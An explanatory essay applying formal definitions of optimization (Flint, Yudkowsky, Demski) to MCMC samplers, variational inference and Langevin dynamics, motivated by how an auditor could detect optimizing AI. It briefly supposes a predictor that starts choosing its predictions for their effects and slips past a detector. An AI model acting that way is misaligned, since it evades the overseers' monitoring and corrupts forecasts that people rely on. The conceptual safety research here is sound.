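# Applying formal definitions of optimization to samplers and variational inference

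## Three ways to compute a posterior, and why it matters whether they optimize

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each of a set of hypotheses and, given new data, shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted the data well. Calculating the revised probabilities exactly usually takes too much computation, so statisticians approximate them. Several of their methods look a lot like optimization because a program starts from a poor answer, changes it many times, and ends up near a good one.

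Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about systems that push the world hard toward some outcome. They have tried to define "optimization" precisely enough to identify those systems. Dovetail, a group working on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what agents are), writes in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition has yet been accepted, and that the question matters because powerful AI is dangerous through its ability to strongly optimize its environment. Methods of Bayesian inference are good test cases for the candidate definitions because any optimizing they do seems to stay inside the computer.

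### Bayes' rule and its expensive denominator

The *prior* $P(h)$ is the probability of a hypothesis $h$ before the data come in. The *likelihood* $P(D \mid h)$ is the probability that $h$ gave to the data $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of $h$ once the data count:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The numerator involves only one hypothesis and is often easy to compute. The denominator, which statisticians call the normalizing constant or the evidence, adds up the same product over every hypothesis. If a hypothesis consists of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, the sum has 1,024 terms. With 300 questions it has about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When the unknowns are continuous, the sum becomes an integral over a space with one dimension per unknown. *A First Course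 in Monte Carlo Methods* (Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas, 2024) gives the example of cleaning up a noisy high-resolution image, where every pixel is an unknown. It notes that before random sampling became practical, Bayesians had to keep to problems with few dimensions and to priors chosen to give the posterior a known formula.

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels from any ratio of posterior probabilities. We therefore need only the two numerators to compute how much more probable $h$ is than $h'$. All three methods below use this fact.

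### A posterior small enough to check

Suppose 1,024 hypotheses, $h_1$ to $h_{1024}$, each have a prior probability of 1/1,024, and the data give $h_1$ a posterior probability of 0.5. Sixteen others, $h_2$ to $h_{17}$, get 0.025 each, or 0.4 together. The remaining 1,007 share the last 0.1 equally, at about 0.0001 each.

Since the prior is uniform, these numbers also show how well each hypothesis predicted the data. $h_1$ gave the data 20 times the probability that any one of the sixteen did, and about 5,000 times the probability that any one in the tail did. It is by far the best single guess, but it still has a 50% chance of being false. A laptop can compute this posterior exactly, so anyone can check how far an approximate method is from the correct answer.

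Measuring the shortfall takes a way to compare two probability distributions. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an approximation $q$ and a posterior $p$ it is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_h q(h) \log_2 \frac{q(h)}{p(h)}$$

The divergence is measured in bits if the logarithms are base two and in nats if they are natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Swapping the arguments can change its value, sometimes drastically, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, if $q$ puts all its probability on $h_1$, then $D(q \,\|\, p) = \log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit, but $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is infinite because $q$ gives zero probability to 1,023 hypotheses that have positive probability under $p$.

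The choice of direction therefore depends on which errors are tolerable. The reverse divergence, $D(q \,\|\, p)$, penalizes an approximation for putting weight where the posterior has little, while the forward divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q)$, penalizes it for missing regions where the posterior has substantial weight. *MCMC-driven learning* (Bouchard-Côté, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) calls the forward divergence mass covering, meaning that when the posterior has several separate peaks, minimizing it generally avoids an approximation that collapses onto one of them.

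### The Metropolis algorithm

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, is a random walk over hypotheses that visits each one, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now. The Metropolis algorithm is the classic recipe for building a suitable one:

1. Propose. From the current hypothesis $h$, pick another, $h'$, at random, in such a way that the reverse proposal would be just as likely.
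2. Compare. Compute the ratio $r$ of the posterior probability of $h'$ to that of $h$. The denominator cancels.
3. Accept or reject. If $r$ is at least 1, move to $h'$. If not, move with probability $r$; otherwise stay put and count $h$ once more.

The share of steps that the walk spends at a hypothesis is the estimate of its probability.

Unlike hill climbing, this method sometimes moves to worse hypotheses, at a rate that keeps the posterior unchanged. Suppose the walk in the example proposes each of the other 1,023 hypotheses with equal probability. At $h_2$, it always accepts a proposed move to $h_1$. At $h_1$, it accepts a proposed move to $h_2$ with probability 0.025/0.5, or one time in twenty. Now imagine many walkers distributed according to the posterior. Half of them are at $h_1$, and a twentieth of those accept a move to $h_2$ when it is proposed. A fortieth are at $h_2$, and all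 of those accept a move to $h_1$ when it is proposed. The two flows are therefore equal. The same holds for every pair of hypotheses, a property called *detailed balance*, so once the walkers are distributed according to the posterior, they stay that way. Because this walk can get from any hypothesis to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle, the distribution of its position approaches the posterior from any starting point.

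That can take a long time. In this version the walk leaves $h_1$ with probability 1/1,023 per step and enters it from elsewhere with the same probability. It therefore spends the correct half of its time there, but each visit lasts 1,023 steps on average. A run of a few hundred steps could easily spend every step at $h_1$. Practitioners discard the early part of a run, the "burn-in", and apply diagnostic tests to the rest. These tests can reveal that a chain has not converged, as Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas stress, but they cannot guarantee that it has.

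### Variational inference

Variational inference uses no random walk and instead looks for the member of a family of simple distributions that is closest to the posterior, usually as measured by the reverse KL divergence. Members of the family differ in a few adjustable parameters. The procedure starts with arbitrary parameter values, then repeatedly finds and makes a small change that lowers the divergence, stopping when no small change lowers it further.

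This sounds circular, as the posterior is the thing nobody can compute. The way out is again the constant denominator. Write $c$ for it. Then

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \log_2 c - \mathrm{ELBO}(q)$$

where the ELBO, short for evidence lower bound, is the average log-likelihood of the data under $q$ minus the KL divergence $D(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$. Both of those terms involve only known quantities. Since $c$ does not depend on $q$, raising the ELBO by one bit lowers the divergence by one bit, even though the value of $c$ remains unknown. The two terms pull against each other: one rewards fitting the data, the other rewards staying near the prior.

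For the running example, we can use a deliberately crude family with a single parameter $a$. Each member gives $h_1$ probability $a$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,023 hypotheses. The divergence is 3.16 bits at the prior, where $a = 1/1{,}024$. It falls to 1.09 bits at $a = 0.5$, reaches a minimum of 0.71 bits at $a \approx 0.82$, then rises to 1 bit at $a = 1$. The method therefore gives $h_1$ a probability of about 0.82 instead of the correct 0.5.

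The minimization worked correctly. The family cannot weight any of the sixteen decent alternatives more heavily than any of the 1,007 poor ones, so most of the weight taken off $h_1$ goes to the poor ones, and the reverse divergence penalizes that heavily. Minimizing the forward divergence would give exactly $a = 0.5$, but its formula averages over the posterior, and drawing from the posterior is the original problem.

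Practical families are richer. A popular one, the mean-field family, treats the unknowns as independent, so it needs only ten numbers for ten yes-or-no questions instead of 1,023. It fails when the answers are strongly correlated. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas describe variational inference as often much faster than MCMC and better suited to large datasets, but without the same guarantee of convergence. More computation brings a Metropolis walk closer to the posterior, but a variational method can get no closer than the best member of its family.

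### Hypothesis search

Hypothesis search looks for one or a few hypotheses that score well, rather than representing the whole posterior. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski describes a typical optimization algorithm as one that constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, tries again, and outputs a single choice after many rounds. Hypothesis search fits this description closely, with likelihood times prior (the numerator of Bayes' rule) as the feedback. Variants differ mainly in how they pick the next candidate. The simplest draws candidates at random and keeps the best so far, while others try small changes to a promising candidate.

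In the example, a search that checks hypotheses in random order without repeats finds $h_1$ after about 512 checks on average. It then returns $h_1$, which is correctly the most probable hypothesis. It cannot also report that $h_1$ has only an even chance of being true, because a score without the denominator is not a probability. Keeping a longer list helps somewhat, since the best seventeen hypotheses hold 90% of the posterior, but the search cannot compute that figure without estimating what it left out.

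### Which kind of optimization

How these methods are classified matters in practice because some researchers want to build AI that only predicts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose one such design, the Scientist AI, and argue that it could forecast what agents will do without being an agent that picks its answers to achieve goals. Its core is a predictor that approximates a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, as closely as the available computing power allows, either directly with a neural network or by averaging over sampled explanations. Any such predictor has to use something like the methods above. If an auditor's detector for optimizers responds to every program that converges on a good answer, it will flag all such predictors and won't help the auditor tell which of them are dangerous. If the auditor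 exempts everything that looks like inference, the detector may pass a system that has started to choose its predictions for their effects.

Two families of definition could supply the detector, one based on movement and the other on improbability. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of states to a small target set and keeps doing so when perturbed. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) ranks outcomes by preference and measures how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. Neither definition requires the states or outcomes to be outside a computer, and Flint's opening example is a program that calculates the square root of two.

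That does not settle the distinction that matters to the auditor, between inference optimization and agency-relevant optimization. *Inference optimization* is computation that improves an approximation to a posterior without favouring any state of the outside world. When the variational method above moves $a$ from 1/1,024 to 0.82, it brings $q$ closer to $p$. Had the data favoured $h_2$ over $h_1$, the same procedure with a family built around $h_2$ would have worked equally well. *Agency-relevant optimization* has a target outside the computation, such as the temperature of a room or the result of an election. The distinction does not depend on what the hypotheses are about. Improving an approximation to a posterior over who will win an election is still inference optimization, provided that nothing in the process favours one winner over another.

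Existing terms do not make this distinction. Statisticians classify methods by what they want from them. Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, for example, list one common form of variational inference as an optimization problem, MCMC with self-tuning steps as a sampling problem, and several hybrids as both. Demski's distinction in *Selection vs Control* comes closer. A selection process tries out explicit candidates and scores them, while a control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. This does not simply match inference to selection and agency to control. A chess program selects among moves internally in order to control a real game, and Demski observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, so finding selection in a system does not show what the selected item is for. Metropolis sampling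 also fits poorly under selection, because Demski's selection processes are judged only by their final output, while a sampler's whole path counts.

A useful definition would have to distinguish a sampler that estimates what will happen from a system that uses similar methods to make something happen. It should also classify the Metropolis algorithm and variational inference the same way whenever they return the same probabilities for the same purpose. A definition that classifies them differently in that case depends on the method of calculation, which the auditor doesn't need to know.

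## Convergence to a small target set: Markov chain Monte Carlo

Flint's definition is about movement, so a sampler, which never stops moving, is a natural first case to try. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of states, its *target configurations*, from any state in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*. The system must still head for the same targets if something disturbs it on the way.

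The square-root program in Flint's essay shows how the parts of the definition fit together. It stores a current estimate $x$ and repeatedly moves it down the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate mid-run, the next steps bring it back to 1.414, a recovery few programs could make. Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can represent, but this is too broad. The program as printed would settle on minus the square root of two if it started from −1, and would diverge if it started from 100. This isn't a problem for the definition, since every basin has an edge.

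### What the conditions exclude

Flint says that billiard balls rolling on a table are not an optimizing system, because an optimizing system must still head for the same target set after it is disturbed. The balls always converge to some resting arrangement, but if we nudge one while they are rolling, they stop in a different arrangement and nothing brings them back to the one they were heading for.

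The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, which is a tiny part of the space they could otherwise occupy, yet a bottle cap is not intuitively an optimizer. Flint answers that the water starts inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A molecule placed outside the bottle would not tend to move back in.

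The universe as a whole is harder to exclude. It tends toward maximum entropy from any starting point and will keep doing so whatever we do to it. However, nearly all possible configurations of matter are already at or near maximum entropy, so the target set takes up almost the whole basin. Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one, since the definition doesn't specify how small the target set must be.

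Systems that pass differ in *robustness*, Flint's term for how many ways, and how severely, we can disturb a system before it stops heading for the target. A ball rolling into a valley recovers from a push but not from a wall across its path, while a ball with a capable robot looking after it recovers from both.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, pointed out in a review of the essay that this is the standard notion of an *attractor* in dynamical systems theory. She added that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system still inside the basin must tend toward the target. Flint also notes the connection to attractors. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail accepts that simple systems with attractors count as optimizers, but considers them boring and agents the interesting class.

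### A single chain

We can apply Flint's definition directly to the running example, although Flint does not discuss samplers. The system's state is the hypothesis that the Metropolis walk currently occupies. The obvious candidate for a target set is $h_1$ to $h_{17}$, which make up 1.7% of the hypotheses and hold 90% of the posterior probability.

From any of the other 1,007 hypotheses, about one proposal in 60 lands in this set, and the walk accepts all of those because they are improvements. A chain moved out of the set therefore returns in about 60 steps on average. Kosoy's point about redundancy holds exactly here because the next step depends only on the current hypothesis, so a chain moved to $h_{500}$ behaves just like one that started there.

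The chain reaches the target set as the ball in the valley does, but unlike the ball, it leaves again. It typically stays in the set for about 540 steps, then spends about 60 outside. Flint allows a system to wander or loop among its targets, but these excursions go outside the set. Shrinking the target set to $h_1$ makes the problem worse, because the chain is then outside it half the time.

Whether the chain has a small target set therefore depends on how much time we allow it to spend outside that set. The table gives the smallest set of hypotheses in which the chain spends the required share of a long run, first with the data and then without any.

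| Absence tolerated | Smallest set, with the data | Smallest set, no data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 hypothesis (0.1% of the space) | 512 (50%) |
| 10% | 17 (1.7%) | 922 (90%) |
| 1% | 924 (90%) | 1,014 (99%) |

The sampler passes comfortably if we tolerate 10%. At 1%, we have to add 907 of the poor hypotheses to the set, and the sampler fails for the same reason as the universe.

The last column shows the program run without data. The posterior is then the same as the uniform prior, so the walk accepts every proposal and wanders over all the hypotheses. Any set that contains the walk 90% of the time must include 90% of the hypotheses. The code is the same with and without data. Changing the 2 in Flint's square-root program to a 3 would move its target, but the program would still be an optimizing system. Removing the sampler's data, however, removes its target.

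In one sense, the sampler recovers from disturbances better with no data than with data. Real programs use pseudorandom numbers, so a given starting seed always produces the same run. Suppose we overwrite the current hypothesis at step 5,000 and leave the random numbers alone. Suppose also that the walk can propose the hypothesis it already occupies, which changes almost nothing and simplifies the arithmetic. The edited run and the original receive identical proposals, and once both accept the same one, they stay identical. With the data, the chance of this is at least 1 in 512 at every step, while with no data both runs accept the next proposal and the edit has no further effect. This resembles Flint's observation that the square-root program gives the same output, bit for bit, after someone has tampered with it. Recovery from disturbance is therefore not evidence of a small target set,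 and we have to check the two conditions separately.

### Burn-in and what comes after

One way to defend the idea that a sampler optimizes is to consider only the early part of its run. According to *dynamics and MCMC* (2010), a post on an astronomy research blog, astronomers use MCMC for three jobs: searching among many local optima for the best one, descending into it, and drawing fair samples from the posterior. The first two are optimization in the ordinary sense, and a chain looks like an optimizer while doing them. In the example, a chain that starts at one of the 1,007 poor hypotheses has an 82% chance of being at one of the best seventeen after 200 steps.

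Flint suggests a refinement that might capture this: asking only whether a system tends toward its target up to some time $T$. Flint's reason is that everything eventually decays, including robots and trees. *Defining optimization* raises a related difficulty about ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread over the whole state space, and suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory.

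A Metropolis chain is designed to be ergodic. Over a million steps, it will spend about 100 steps at each of the worst hypotheses, as it must to estimate their probabilities correctly. A time limit doesn't help much here, because the chain can leave the target set on the step after it arrives, and its probability of being inside only approaches 90% from below. A time limit does help with a robot that works for ten years and then rusts, because the robot stays on target until then.

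### Samples in many dimensions avoid the best hypothesis

In the running example, the best hypothesis has half of the posterior probability. A single hypothesis rarely has that much when there are many unknowns. Suppose a hypothesis consists of answers to 300 yes-or-no questions, the answers are independent under the posterior, and one answer to each question has a posterior probability of 90%. The most probable hypothesis contains the likelier answer to every question, and its probability is $0.9^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-14}$.

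A sample from this posterior typically contains about 30 unlikely answers, give or take 5. Each hypothesis with exactly 30 is $4 \times 10^{28}$ times less probable than the best one, but there are about $2 \times 10^{41}$ of them. A sampler is therefore almost always at a hypothesis with roughly 30 unlikely answers and almost never at the best one.

With continuous unknowns, the samples gather in a thin shell. If the posterior is a standard normal distribution in each of 1,000 dimensions, its density is highest at the centre, yet samples lie about 31.6 from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The volume at distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{999}$, and this growth outweighs the falling density out to about 31.6.

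This matters for the choice of target set. Only about one sample in 100,000 falls in the natural choice, a set around the best hypothesis that includes, say, every hypothesis with at most ten unlikely answers. If we place the chain exactly at the best hypothesis, it moves to worse ones, and it does so every time we put it back.

Suppose the target set is all hypotheses with between 15 and 45 unlikely answers. These make up less than one in $10^{36}$ of the possibilities but hold 99.7% of the posterior. Suppose also that each proposal changes one randomly chosen answer. A chain that starts from random answers, about 150 of them unlikely, needs roughly 560 steps to get down to 45. By Flint's definition, this sampler is a far better optimizing system than the one with 1,024 hypotheses, because its target set is a much smaller fraction of the possibilities and the chain spends more of its time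 there.

The sampler converges to the set of *typical* hypotheses. It would still meet the definition if we added the best hypothesis to that set, along with every other hypothesis that has fewer than 15 unlikely answers, so we can't tell from the definition whether the best hypothesis is part of the target. An auditor using Flint's definition would flag this sampler, but would miss it if they looked for a program climbing toward the highest-scoring answer.

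### The distribution of the chain

The probability distribution of the chain's position converges, even though the position itself keeps changing. A distribution over 1,024 hypotheses is a list of 1,024 probabilities that add up to 1, so we can treat it as a point in a 1,023-dimensional space. Each step of the Metropolis algorithm moves this point according to a fixed, deterministic rule.

Wang (2020), in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*, works out this movement exactly for chains whose proposals do not depend on the current position. Uniform proposals are the simplest case. At $h_1$, one step of the algorithm amounts to staying put with probability 511/512 and otherwise drawing a fresh hypothesis from the posterior. (Half of those draws are $h_1$ again, which is why the chain leaves only once in 1,024 steps.) If the chain starts at $h_1$, its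 distribution after $t$ steps is therefore a mixture:

$$\left(\tfrac{511}{512}\right)^t \times \text{"still at } h_1\text{"} \;+\; \left[1 - \left(\tfrac{511}{512}\right)^t\right] \times \text{the posterior}$$

Here 512 is the ratio of the posterior probability of $h_1$ to the probability of proposing it. After about 355 steps, the posterior makes up half of the mixture. After 2,000 steps it makes up 98%, and the probability of every event is within 0.01 of the correct value. The *mixing time* is the number of steps needed to get within a chosen distance of the posterior. Wang also proves that this distance shrinks at the same long-run rate from every starting hypothesis.

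Under this description, the sampler meets all of Flint's conditions. The target set is a single point, the posterior, and the basin contains every possible distribution. If we disturb the distribution, for example by moving all the walkers to $h_{500}$, it returns to the posterior.

Unfortunately, almost everything else also meets the definition. As Wang recalls, the convergence of the Metropolis walk is a case of a general theorem about Markov chains. The theorem also covers the sampler with no data, whose target is the uniform distribution, and the repeated shuffling of a pack of cards. When we applied the definition to single states, we could exclude a system that drifts toward disorder because its target set contained nearly every state. We can't exclude it when we apply the definition to distributions, because the uniform distribution is a single point in that space. Here the definition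 can only distinguish a chain that converges from one that gets stuck.

### Langevin dynamics as steepest descent

There is a stronger argument for calling sampling optimization. Some samplers do more than converge to the posterior: they reduce the KL divergence from it, and do so by the steepest available route. The classic case is Langevin dynamics, a sampler for continuous unknowns. Write $p$ for the posterior density and let $f(x) = -\ln p(x)$, so that a low $f$ means a probable $x$. The walker moves according to

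$$dX = -\nabla f(X)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW$$

The first term pushes the walker downhill on $f$ at a speed equal to the slope. The second adds continual random jitter, called Brownian motion. The unknown denominator of Bayes' rule drops out again, since it shifts $f$ by a constant and doesn't change its slope.

*Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Vempala and Wibisono, 2019) describes how the distribution changes. Let $\rho$ be the density of many such walkers.

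1. The crowd follows the Fokker–Planck equation, $\partial \rho/\partial t = \nabla\cdot(\rho\nabla f) + \Delta\rho$. The first term is the downhill push, and the second is the spreading caused by the jitter.
2. Since $f = -\ln p$ and $\Delta\rho = \nabla\cdot(\rho\nabla\ln\rho)$, the two terms combine into $\partial \rho/\partial t = \nabla\cdot\left(\rho\,\nabla\ln\frac{\rho}{p}\right)$. Probability flows with velocity $-\nabla\ln(\rho/p)$, away from places with too many walkers for the posterior and toward places with too few.
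3. Differentiating the KL divergence along this flow gives $\frac{d}{dt}D(\rho\,\|\,p) = -\int\rho\,\left|\nabla\ln\frac{\rho}{p}\right|^2dx$. The integral, called the relative Fisher information, is never negative and is zero only when $\rho = p$. The divergence therefore falls until the crowd matches the posterior.

It remains to show that the descent is steepest. If the crowd moved with some other velocity $v$, the divergence would change at the rate $\int\rho\,v\cdot\nabla\ln(\rho/p)\,dx$. The *Wasserstein metric* measures the speed of a changing distribution by the walkers' average squared speed, $\int\rho|v|^2dx$. If we limit this quantity, the divergence falls fastest when $v$ points exactly against $\nabla\ln(\rho/p)$, and the Langevin crowd already moves in that direction. Wibisono (2018), in *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures*, credits this result to Jordan, Kinderlehrer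 and Otto (1998). Wibisono describes Langevin dynamics as the steepest descent flow that "attracts any initial distribution" to the target, which is very close to Flint's vocabulary.

How fast the divergence falls depends on the posterior. The useful condition is the *log-Sobolev inequality*, which says that for some constant $\alpha > 0$ and every $\rho$, the relative Fisher information is at least $2\alpha D(\rho\,\|\,p)$. In other words, the slope is steep wherever the divergence is large, so there are no plateaus on which the descent could stall. Together with step 3, this gives

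$$D(\rho_t\,\|\,p) \le e^{-2\alpha t}D(\rho_0\,\|\,p)$$

Posteriors with one well-defined peak satisfy the inequality with a reasonable $\alpha$. Mixtures of several peaks can satisfy it too, but if the peaks are far apart, $\alpha$ can be so small that the guarantee is useless in practice, because the walkers rarely cross the valley between them.

A one-dimensional example can be solved exactly. Let the walkers start from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$, and let the posterior be $N(2,1)$. The crowd's variance stays at 1 and its mean at time $t$ is $2 - 2e^{-t}$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared difference of their means, so

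$$D(\rho_t\,\|\,p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2e^{-t}\right)^2 = 2e^{-2t} \text{ nats}$$

The KL divergence is 2 nats at the start, 0.27 at $t=1$ and 0.005 at $t=3$. Here $\alpha = 1$, and the log-Sobolev bound holds with equality.

Meanwhile, no individual walker settles down. Even at $t = 100$, about 16% of them are below 1 at any moment, and they keep changing places with the others. If we switched off the jitter, every walker would converge to 2, the most probable value. That would be ordinary optimization of the state, but the crowd would collapse to a point and its KL divergence from the posterior would grow without limit. Wibisono's decomposition of the divergence shows why:

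$$D(\rho\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_\rho[f] - H(\rho)$$

The first term is the average of $f$ over the crowd, and $H$ is the crowd's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Plain descent lowers only the first term. The jitter raises the entropy, and the two effects balance at the posterior.

### How much steepest descent proves

The Metropolis walk on 1,024 hypotheses has no gradient to follow, but a similar result covers it. *Gradient flows of the entropy for finite Markov chains* (Maas, 2011) shows that if a chain on a finite set satisfies detailed balance, can reach every state, and takes its steps at random times instead of regular intervals, its distribution follows steepest descent on the KL divergence from the stationary distribution. The ordinary Wasserstein metric doesn't work on a discrete space, so Maas constructed a new one.

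That construction weakens the case for treating steepest descent as a mark of optimization. Maas's metric contains the chain's own transition probabilities, so each chain has its own notion of distance under which its path is the steepest. This includes the sampler with no data, which descends toward the uniform distribution. Similarly, Langevin dynamics with a flat $f$ is just heat diffusion, but it is also steepest ascent on entropy.

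The choice of KL divergence as the objective is less arbitrary. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Sampling via Gradient Flows in the Space of Probability Measures* that KL divergence is the only *f-divergence*, up to scaling, whose steepest descent never requires the normalizing constant. The f-divergences are a broad family of measures that compare two distributions through the ratio of their densities. This result gives statisticians a good reason to use KL divergence, but it does not make the process any more like steering.

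A computer has to simulate Langevin dynamics in finite steps, which introduces an error. The simplest version moves the walker by $-\epsilon\nabla f$ and then adds random noise with variance $2\epsilon$. Wibisono shows that this converges to a slightly wrong distribution even in the easiest cases. For the target $N(2,1)$ and a step size of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the walkers' variance settles at about 1.05 instead of 1. Wibisono later notes in *Mixing Time of the Proximal Sampler in Relative Fisher Information* (2025) that adding the accept-or-reject step of the Metropolis family removes the error. Flint's definition treats both versions the same, because each returns to a single target distribution when disturbed, although only the corrected version's target is the posterior.

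### Whether a distribution is a physical configuration

Flint would probably object to the distribution-level analysis. Flint discusses a computer running gradient descent and warns against treating the set of possible answers as the configuration space. The configurations should be physical arrangements of the computer's atoms, so that we study a complete system and not an inert part that something else is optimizing. The target set then consists of the arrangements in which certain memory cells hold the right answer.

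A computer running a single Metropolis chain stores the current hypothesis, the state of its random number generator and usually a record of past visits. It does not store the chain's 1,024 probabilities at step 500. Given the seed, the chain is at one hypothesis at that step, and the distribution describes what we should expect if we don't know the seed. By Flint's standard, the distribution is not a configuration of the machine, and its convergence is not the convergence of a physical system.

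We can make the distribution physical by running a million chains at once. The memory then holds a million hypotheses, and the share of chains at each hypothesis closely matches the distribution. If we move every chain to $h_1$, the share there falls back toward one half and reaches 51% after 2,000 steps. We can now count configurations, which Flint's definition requires. Only about one in $2^{6{,}000{,}000}$ of the ways to assign a million chains to 1,024 hypotheses has shares close to the posterior, so the target set is tiny. With no data, the target is an even spread of roughly 977 chains per hypothesis. Nearly every possible assignment is already close to that, so the target set is not small and the system fails the definition for the same reason as the universe. Counting physical configurations therefore restores the dependence on the data that the abstract version lost.

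For a single chain, the best physical candidate is the record of visits, which is also what the user wants from the program. The shares of visits in this record approach the posterior as the run goes on, and they recover from tampering, though slowly. Suppose that after a million steps someone adds 10,000 false visits to $h_{500}$. Its estimated probability jumps from 0.01% to about 1%. The program never removes the false visits, but later visits dilute them, and after 100 million steps the estimate is down to about 0.02%. The posterior is therefore a target for the record but not for the walker, which has no tendency to stay anywhere. Variational inference needs no such record, because it keeps the parameters of its distribution in memory and adjusts them directly.

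## The same posterior by variational inference, by formula and by trained network

A variational inference program stores the parameters of its approximation and repeatedly adjusts them, so it resembles Flint's square-root program much more than a sampler does. To compare it with other ways of computing the same posterior, we can reuse $N(2,1)$ from the Langevin example and choose a prior and data that produce it. Let the unknown quantity $\theta$ have the prior $N(0,2)$, where the second number is the variance. An instrument whose errors also have variance 2 gives one reading, $y = 4$. The prior and the reading are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between 0 and 4, and the posterior variance is 1.

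### Deriving the evidence lower bound

Raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) derive this relation in *Variational Inference*. As before, $c$ is the denominator of Bayes' rule, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over the approximation $q$.

1. By definition, the divergence is a difference between two averages: $D(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(\theta \mid y)]$.
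2. Bayes' rule splits the log of the posterior into three parts: $\ln p(\theta \mid y) = \ln p(y \mid \theta) + \ln p(\theta) - \ln c$.
3. Since $\ln c$ is the same for every $\theta$, averaging leaves it unchanged. Substituting the second line into the first gives

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \ln c - \Big(\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(y \mid \theta)] - D(q\,\|\,\text{prior})\Big)$$

The part in large brackets is the ELBO. The divergence cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds $\ln c$, the log of the evidence.

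Now let the approximation be $N(m,1)$, where only the mean $m$ can vary. The table shows the terms, in nats, for three values of $m$.

| $m$ | Average log-likelihood | Divergence from the prior | ELBO | Divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.5 | 0.1 | −5.6 | 2 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 1.1 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 4.1 | −5.6 | 2 |

The best value would be $m = 4$ based on the reading alone and $m = 0$ based on the prior alone. The last two columns add up to −3.6 in every row, which is $\ln c$. For any $m$, the ELBO is $\ln c - (m-2)^2/2$.

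A program that raises the ELBO has access only to the values in the fourth column. If its ELBO levels off at −3.6, it has no way to determine whether it has matched the posterior or only reached the best member of a poor family. Relatedly, Blei and colleagues mention that some statisticians compare models by their ELBOs as a substitute for the evidence, which sometimes works in practice but has no theoretical justification.

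### Overwriting the estimate

To raise the ELBO, the program computes its slope with respect to $m$. The log-likelihood contributes $(4-m)/2$ and the prior contributes $-m/2$, for a total of $2-m$. With a step size of 0.1, each update is therefore

$$m \leftarrow m + 0.1\,(2 - m)$$

and every step removes a tenth of the remaining error. Suppose the program has settled at 2 and someone uses a debugger to overwrite $m$ with 10. The error jumps to 8 and the divergence to 32 nats. After 50 more steps the error is $8 \times 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.04, and the divergence is below 0.001 nats. Overwriting $m$ with one million only delays the recovery to about 160 steps.

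The variational program behaves like the square-root program that *The ground of optimization* describes, and it passes Flint's test for the same reason. The estimate occupies a real memory cell, nearly every value the cell can hold leads to 2, and if someone changes the value, the program corrects it without outside help. A single stored number is enough to make the distribution a physical part of this machine, whereas the sampler in the previous section needed a million parallel chains or a long record of visits.

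The variational program passes even without data. If we delete the reading, the ELBO is minus the divergence from the prior, so $m$ moves to 0 and returns there after any edit. A Metropolis chain loses its small target set without data, because its state is a hypothesis. The variational program's state is a parameter, so its target is a single value of $m$ however widely the corresponding distribution spreads over $\theta$.

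A program can also pass with a wrong answer. The one-parameter family for the 1,024 hypotheses had its lowest divergence at $a \approx 0.82$, although the correct probability of $h_1$ was 0.5. If we overwrite $a$ with 0.5, the program moves it back to 0.82, as robustly as the other program returns to the correct probability.

The program is not robust to every edit. If someone changes the stored reading from 4 to 10, $m$ converges to 5 and will return to 5 after later edits. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change gives it a new target while leaving its tendency to converge intact. Inference programs are retargeted in normal use, since every new dataset sets a new target.

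### Several basins

The ELBO in this example has one peak. Blei and colleagues note that in practice the divergence usually has local minima, so the program's result depends on its starting point.

The mean-field family, which treats the unknowns as independent, shows how this happens. Suppose the answers to two yes-or-no questions agree with a posterior probability of 95%, with both-yes and both-no equally likely. *Coordinate ascent*, a common procedure for fitting this family, finds the best probability for the first answer while holding the second answer's probability fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. According to *Annealed variational mixtures for disease subtyping and biomarker discovery* (2024), the ELBO rises with every update until the procedure reaches a local optimum.

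The program settles on one of two solutions, either a 92% probability of yes for both questions or an 8% probability for both. Neither describes the posterior well, because each answer, taken separately, has a 50% chance of being yes. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) illustrates the same effect with a continuous, two-peaked posterior, where minimizing the reverse KL divergence makes the approximation concentrate on one peak.

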